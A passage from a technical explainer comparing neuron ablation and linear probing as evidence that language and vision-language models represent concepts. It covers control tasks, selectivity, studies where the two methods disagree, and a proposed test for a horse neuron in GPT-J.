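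None of the objections therefore refutes the claim that the neurons affect the output. In GPT-J, switching off the top-ranked neurons made the noun much less likely, and nothing in the dispute over facts gives a reason to doubt this. The claim that the model depends on the neurons holds only for large sets of them and for the caption used to select them. The results for capitals suggest that, even when a model can use a piece of information, it often has another way to reach the answer.

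The interventions are specific only in a relative sense, affecting the target concept more than others. This is clearest for cultures, though only in two of three models. For objects in captions, the best evidence is Sato and Takagi's two-stage filter, which suppressed the target's name and left most other names intact.

None of these results establishes that the models use these neurons to represent concepts. The strongest supporting tests changed many directions in the residual stream at once, and the information involved went well beyond the concept's name. This fits a code spread over many neurons better than one in which a few neurons stand for a country or a horse. A distributed code would also explain why GPT-J's captions mentioned lions and tigers at intermediate stages of the dog's removal, and why neurons for one culture matter a little for another.

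An experiment combining the two approaches could support the stronger claim. Researchers would use some pictures of horses to choose neurons, set those neurons to their usual values for horses while the model processes a picture of a cow, and ask what equipment a rider would need for this animal. The values would have to come from captioning runs, so that they don't already carry the answer to the question. If the probability of "saddle" rose much more than the neurons' output vectors could explain, the model would be using the neurons' activity as information about the animal.

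## How the evidence compares with probing

Researchers can also look for a concept without changing the model. They record the model's activations on many pictures and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations alone whether a picture shows a horse. Probing usually takes less computation than intervening, and it often works very well. But a probe can use any information in the activations, including information that has no effect on the caption.

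### What a probe's accuracy means

Most probes are linear. For a yes-or-no property such as the presence of a horse, a linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{horse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $u$ and the constant $b$ using labeled pictures, while keeping the language model's own weights fixed. Then they test the probe on new pictures. If it classifies 90% of them correctly, the activations contain information related to horses that a weighted sum can extract.

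That score means little unless we know what guessing would achieve. If 67% of the test pictures show horses, a probe that always answers yes scores 67%. If researchers train a probe on each of GPT-J's 28 layers and report the best test score, some of that score is also luck. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), which examines vision-language models, avoids this by using one part of the data to choose the layer and another to test the probe.

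### Why probes need control tasks

A probe can score well even on new data by memorising. For example, a probe trained to label words in sentences as nouns or verbs could learn to label "walk" as a verb every time, without using anything the model computed about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

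$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure, most of its success could have come from memorisation. But the same method looked highly selective in the paper's other tests, and the paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. The model's activations usually identify the word, which makes the random labels easier to learn.

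*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word the same label everywhere, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. This makes the control an unnatural task that rewards pure memorisation. These objections apply to the exact value of selectivity, but some control is still needed.

In a control task for pictures, the random labels have to belong to something that recurs across photographs. If each photograph had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text models, assigned labels by position in a chain of reasoning steps. For captions, one could give each kind of background a random label, such as 1 for fields and kitchens and 0 for beaches and streets. If a probe learned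 these labels easily, a probe for horses could also succeed by recognising fields.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, found a similar shortcut. They trained probes to identify the colour of the shape labelled A in a diagram. At some patches, the probes were almost perfect because they detected whatever colour was in the patch, whether or not it belonged to A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams with no shape labelled A, for which the correct answer was "absent".

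### Reading information and depending on it

A control task can show that a probe isn't just memorising, but not that the model's output depends on the information the probe detects. Suppose an intervention adds a small change $\delta$ to the activations. The total inside the probe changes by $u\cdot\delta$, while the logit of "horse" changes by roughly $\nabla y\cdot\delta$, where $\nabla y$ is the gradient used in attribution scores. Training the probe determines $u$, but the language model's later layers determine $\nabla y$, so the two need not point in similar directions.

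Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on pictures of horses and 0 on other pictures, and later layers add 0.5 to the logit for "horse" for each unit of its activation. Neuron B has an activation of 4 on pictures of horses and 0 on others, but no later layer responds to it. A probe trained on both neurons will probably rely mostly on B, because B's values are further apart. Zeroing B would then ruin the probe's accuracy without changing the caption. Zeroing A would lower the logit for "horse" by 0.5 and barely affect the probe.

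*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this distinction by splitting a model's activations into sparse-autoencoder latents. Some latents mattered to both a probe and the model, and others only to the probe. Ablating the shared latents flipped the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of probe-only or random ones. A probe can therefore help find causal units, but many of the units it relies on may be irrelevant to the output.

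### Neurons that probes rank highly

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made this comparison for individual units. They searched multilingual BERT for neurons that carry grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries in a word's vector at a given layer, so they correspond to coordinates of the residual stream rather than hidden units like GPT-J's.

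The comparison covered three ways of ranking neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a probe that assumes each neuron's activations follow a bell curve, and added the most useful neuron at each step. The third, called Probeless, trained no probe but averaged each neuron's activation over words with each value of the attribute, such as past and present tense, and ranked the neurons by how much the averages differed.

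Researchers usually evaluate a neuron ranking by giving a probe only the top-ranked neurons and measuring how well it predicts the attribute. Antverg and Belinkov identify two pitfalls in this approach.

One problem with probing is that its score mixes the quality of the neuron ranking with the quality of the probe. Tests covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and the expected pattern appeared in only about half. In many of the others, the bell-curve probe did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear probe with its own best neurons. The bell-curve probe was also less selective, so some of its advantage came from memorising words.

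The other pitfall is that a ranking can be good at finding encoded information without finding information that the model uses. To test use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons in words' vectors and checked which words the model predicted. In most cases, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the error rate. With 600 to 700 set to zero, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

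This resistance may partly come from the task. The word was in the model's input, so the model could get the right answer by copying it, and hundreds of the remaining neurons could still identify the word.

Shifting the neurons towards another value of the attribute worked better. To turn the present tense into the past, they changed neuron $k$ from $h_k$ to

$$h_k + \alpha_k\,(q_k^{\text{past}} - q_k^{\text{present}})$$

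where each $q_k$ is the neuron's average for that tense. The strength $\alpha_k$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell towards 0 further down the ranking. They counted a change as successful only if the model kept the same basic word with a different value of the attribute. Turning "makes" into "made" was a success, but "make" and "prepared" were not.

For gender in Spanish, shifting 50 Probeless neurons in layer 2 made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were wrong in the intended way. Zeroing the same 50 neurons made 1% of predictions wrong, none in the intended way.

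Shifting more neurons helped only up to a point. After that, total errors kept rising, but the share of intended errors stayed flat or fell slightly. The extra neurons mattered for other properties of the word, so changing them caused unrelated mistakes. A long list of neurons that a probe ranks highly for "horse" will therefore probably include some whose removal damages the caption's description of the field or the rider.

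The bell-curve method, which was often best at probing, never had the highest success rate in the nine cases that Antverg and Belinkov compare most closely. Probeless had the highest rate in five and the linear probe in four. Probeless also needed the fewest neurons in eight of the nine cases and tied for the fewest in the other.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to choose neurons that the model uses. But the test favours Probeless, which ranks neurons by the same difference in averages that determines how far the intervention moves them, so it causes the largest disturbance for a given number of neurons. At a strength of 8, the top neurons move eight times the usual distance between one tense and another, probably well outside their normal range. The comparison between the two probes is more reliable evidence, because neither chooses neurons by how far the intervention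 will move them.

### A counting model where the two methods disagree

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles, from one to ten. The model processes one token for each image patch, plus a CLS token that gathers information about the whole image for the final prediction.

Researchers copied activations between runs on two almost identical pictures, one showing objects A and B and the other showing only A. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-object picture into the one-object run changed the prediction from one to two. Since A was in both pictures, its token must have carried something about the rest of the scene.

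They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens:

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang found the same pattern across 20 pairs of pictures. With a probe alone, they would have missed the role of the object tokens in the middle layers and overstated it in the final ones.

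The probes may have read the count poorly in the middle layers partly because their test was difficult. They had to choose among ten counts and had only 750 training pictures, while copying a token only had to change the model's prediction from one to two. But another experiment suggests that these tokens carry only a rough count. With three objects in the source picture and one in the target, copying the remaining object's token raised the prediction to two but never to three.

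The two "no" results in the table mean different things. The model makes its prediction from the CLS token, so an object token in the last layer can't affect the output, just as an image patch in GPT-J's last layer can't affect the caption. The CLS token in the middle layers can affect the output, but later layers keep adding information from the object tokens, which probably outweighs the copied count. Huang and Chang suggest this explanation but call it preliminary.

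### Perfect accuracy in all 32 layers

Some of the most extreme mismatches come from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models trained on pictures use visual representations when they solve spatial problems in text. In Chameleon-7B, which processes pictures and text as tokens from a shared vocabulary, the researchers removed from the residual stream the direction that separates the average image token from the average text token.

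The comparison used two tasks. The navigation task describes a series of steps and asks whether they lead back to the start, and the logic task asks whether a logical expression is true. A probe on the whole activation vector told the two tasks apart with an accuracy of 1.000 in all 32 layers. Removing the direction had a much more local effect. In layer 5, it lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6. In layer 20, it changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points.

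The perfect score is almost no evidence of spatial reasoning. The navigation questions contain words like "left" and "forward", and the logic questions contain words like "True" and "and", so the probe could tell them apart by vocabulary alone. Zhang and colleagues point this out, and they also trained probes on navigation questions alone. In layer 5, these predicted whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. After correction for the unequal classes, the score was 80.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes could therefore read information about position, but much less accurately than the first probe's score suggests.

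The ablation result also needs caution. Guessing on a yes-or-no question should be right about half the time, but Chameleon's navigation accuracy was 42.0% before the ablation and 14.4% after it. Many of its outputs may not have been usable answers, and the ablation may have made such outputs more common. However, the improvement on the logic task rules out a general failure to answer.

BAGEL, which interprets and generates pictures through separate paths, showed a different mismatch between probing and ablation. In the path for interpreting pictures, a probe restricted to the direction between image and text identified the task with 72.9% accuracy in layer 27, clearly better than probes on random directions. Yet removing this direction from layers 21 to 27 had no selective effect on spatial questions. Removing 16 directions at once lowered scores by 32.3 points on the control tasks but only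 19.7 points on the spatial tasks.

Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite mismatch. A probe on the causal direction in layer 8 identified the task only 54.0% of the time, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing the causal direction cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5% and slightly improved accuracy on a control task. Choosing the direction that best separated the tasks would have missed the one with the large effect.

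These experiments used text without pictures and removed directions that many neurons can contribute to. The results are therefore a general reason not to infer causes from probes, but they don't show how often probes and ablations disagree about single concept neurons in captioning.

### Diagrams where the two methods mostly agree

Probes don't always mislead. Yoshida and colleagues used them to choose where to intervene in Qwen3-VL-8B. Their diagrams contained five labelled shapes, called nodes, with arrows between them. At each image position in each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could predict a given property better than chance.

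They then replaced the activation vectors at all well-probed positions with an average vector and asked the model about the diagram. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions. The table gives the accuracy after replacing well-probed positions minus the accuracy after replacing random ones, in percentage points. The node colours come from a follow-up with flowcharts:

| Part of the model | Node shape | Arrow colour | Node colour (flowcharts) |
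|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, layer 14 | −46.7 | −4.8 | −76.8 |
| Image encoder, layer 27 | −55.7 | −32.9 | −75.4 |
| Language model, layer 0 | −52.0 | −28.8 | −44.0 |
| Language model, layer 18 | −10.4 | −30.7 | −29.8 |
| Language model, layer 35 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

For colour and shape, the answer usually depended on the positions where a probe could read it. The exception is layer 35, near the end of the network. Probes still worked there, but replacing the vectors changed almost nothing, presumably because the model had already moved the information to the text of the question.

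The agreement concerns which positions matter, not what information the model uses there. For a node's shape, the positions where probing worked well clustered around the node itself. Replacing everything at those positions removes the whole node from the model's input, including its label, while random positions mostly contain background. The drop would therefore be large even if the model used quite different information from the probe. Replacing the positions of another node would have been a more demanding control.

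The model failed to answer questions about some properties. When asked which way an arrow points, it was right 53.9% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A probe could read the direction from the same model's activations better than chance. This is fairly direct evidence that the activations contain information the model doesn't use, at least for that question. Interventions can't add much evidence here, because accuracy this close to chance has little room to fall.

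### Changing the probe's answer without changing the words

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) reports that the same kind of intervention affects both a probe and the model's output. In the study, text models read 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and named which of five traits, such as extraversion, each statement measured.

Harada and Hamada looked for selective neurons among the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, the same kind of neuron as in GPT-J. They counted a neuron as selective for a trait if it was more active on statements about that trait than on the other statements. In Llama 3, they then set neurons for a target trait to very high values and neurons for the correct trait to very low ones.

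The researchers first changed the top 30% of neurons in layer 16 and read the result with a probe. For some traits, the probe's prediction switched to the target trait more than 80% of the time. When they changed neurons in only this layer and had the model name the trait itself, it almost never named the target. They had to change 30% of the neurons across the whole model to affect its answers. Even then, it named the target only about 50% of the time in the best cases, and it often named a third trait, usually extraversion.

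We would expect this if the probe and the model weight the same activations differently. The neurons add their vectors directly to the residual stream that the probe reads, while the model's answer also depends on many later layers, which can draw on information from elsewhere.

This finding is also a reason for caution about using a probe to check an intervention. If researchers turned down a captioning model's horse neurons and a probe stopped detecting the horse, they might conclude that they had removed the concept, even though the caption could still say "a man and his horse". The size of the intervention is another reason for caution, because 30% of a model's neurons is far more than the 1.4% at the end of the 2023 ablations. Harada and Hamada also used only 60 statements, so their success rates are rough.

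### What each combination of results allows

For a neuron in a captioning model, a probe and an ablation can give four combinations of results. In the examples, the probe sees only that neuron's activation, and the ablation gives the neuron the value it would have without the horse:

| Result | Captioning example | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and causal | The activation shows whether there is a horse, and "horse" becomes less likely after the ablation | The neuron carries information related to horses, and the word partly depends on its activity |
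| Readable but not causal | The activation shows whether there is a horse, but the probability of "horse" doesn't change | The information is present, but this test found no dependence on the neuron |
| Not readable but causal | The activation doesn't separate horse pictures from others, but "horse" becomes less likely after the ablation | The neuron affects the word, but there is no evidence that it represents horses |
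| Neither | The activation doesn't separate the pictures, and the ablation has no effect | There is no evidence that the neuron matters for horses, at least on its own |

The strongest of the four claims about a set of neurons is that the model uses them as its representation of a concept. Even the best combination of evidence doesn't show this for a horse neuron, because fields and saddles could activate it too.

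The second row is easy to overinterpret because an ablation can miss a neuron that the model uses if redundancy or self-repair hides the loss. This may have happened when Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 400 neurons.

Testing every combination of neurons would take far too long. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) instead trained an intervention to find a small set of units, and replacement values for them, that would change a verb from singular to plural or the reverse. The training also penalised changes to the model's other predictions. In an older type of language model with 1,300 hidden units, changing about five units was enough to reverse the model's preference between the two verb forms in 88.8% of cases. This kind of search can find units that work only in combination, but because it also learns the replacement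 values, it may set units to values that they don't take in normal use.

The result in the third row can have ordinary explanations. The neuron may help to write captions of any kind, as neuron 15864 in GPT-J seems to. It may also carry a small part of a pattern that represents a horse only in combination with other neurons. Yoshida and colleagues note that a linear probe can miss information that has a more complicated form or is held jointly by several positions. A probe on many neurons would help to distinguish these cases, but it would again risk memorising.

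### A combined test for one neuron

Suppose researchers want to test whether a neuron in GPT-J represents horses. They need three separate sets of photographs, one for choosing the neuron, one for training the probe and one for testing both methods. Each set should contain photographs of horses, the same photographs with the horse painted out, and photographs of similar animals such as cows.

They could choose the neuron by its attribution score, or by how well its activation separates the pictures. Either way, the first set can't be too small. With ten pictures of horses and ten without, a neuron whose activations are pure noise has a 1 in 184,756 chance of being more active on every horse picture than on any of the others. GPT-J has 458,752 neurons, so if they were all noise and independent, we would expect two or three to separate the pictures perfectly. With 20 of each, we would expect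 practically none.

The probe for a single neuron classifies a picture as "horse" if the neuron's highest activation on any image patch is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on the second group of pictures. A threshold can't memorise hundreds of photographs, so the more important controls are the pictures of cows and the pictures with the horse painted out. If the neuron is as active on cows as on horses, it may be an animal neuron. It may be responding to the field if it stays active after the horse is removed.

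On the third set, the researchers would run each horse picture twice, once normally and once with the neuron's activation at each patch replaced by its value from the painted-out version. The threshold probe then gives the same answer for the horse picture as for the painted-out version, because the neuron's activations are identical. Any change in the caption therefore comes from the information that the probe was using. It is much harder to make the two methods test the same thing when a probe uses thousands of numbers.

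The researchers should measure how far the logit for "horse" exceeds the next-highest logit. The effect may be only about 0.02, like the highest attribution score for the first photograph in the 2023 supplement. If its standard deviation across pictures is 0.1, the average over 400 pictures would have a standard error of 0.005, which is small enough to distinguish 0.02 from zero. For comparison, the researchers should repeat the measurement with equally active neurons chosen for bridges.

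Comparing individual pictures gives further evidence. If the model depends on this neuron, "horse" should generally lose more of its lead on pictures where painting out the horse lowers the neuron's activation more. If the activation drops a lot but the lead doesn't change, the neuron carries information about the horse but has no causal effect in this test. If the lead falls by the same amount however small the drop in activation is, the intervention is probably flawed.

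A second probe, on the residual stream at the last position, can help explain a null result. The researchers would train it on normal runs, then apply it after changing the neuron. If it still detects the horse and the lead of "horse" hasn't changed, the information probably arrived by another route. They could then also switch off other top-ranked horse neurons and see whether changing the original neuron now has an effect. If the second probe no longer detects the horse but "horse" is as likely as before, the probe depended on the neuron more than the caption did.
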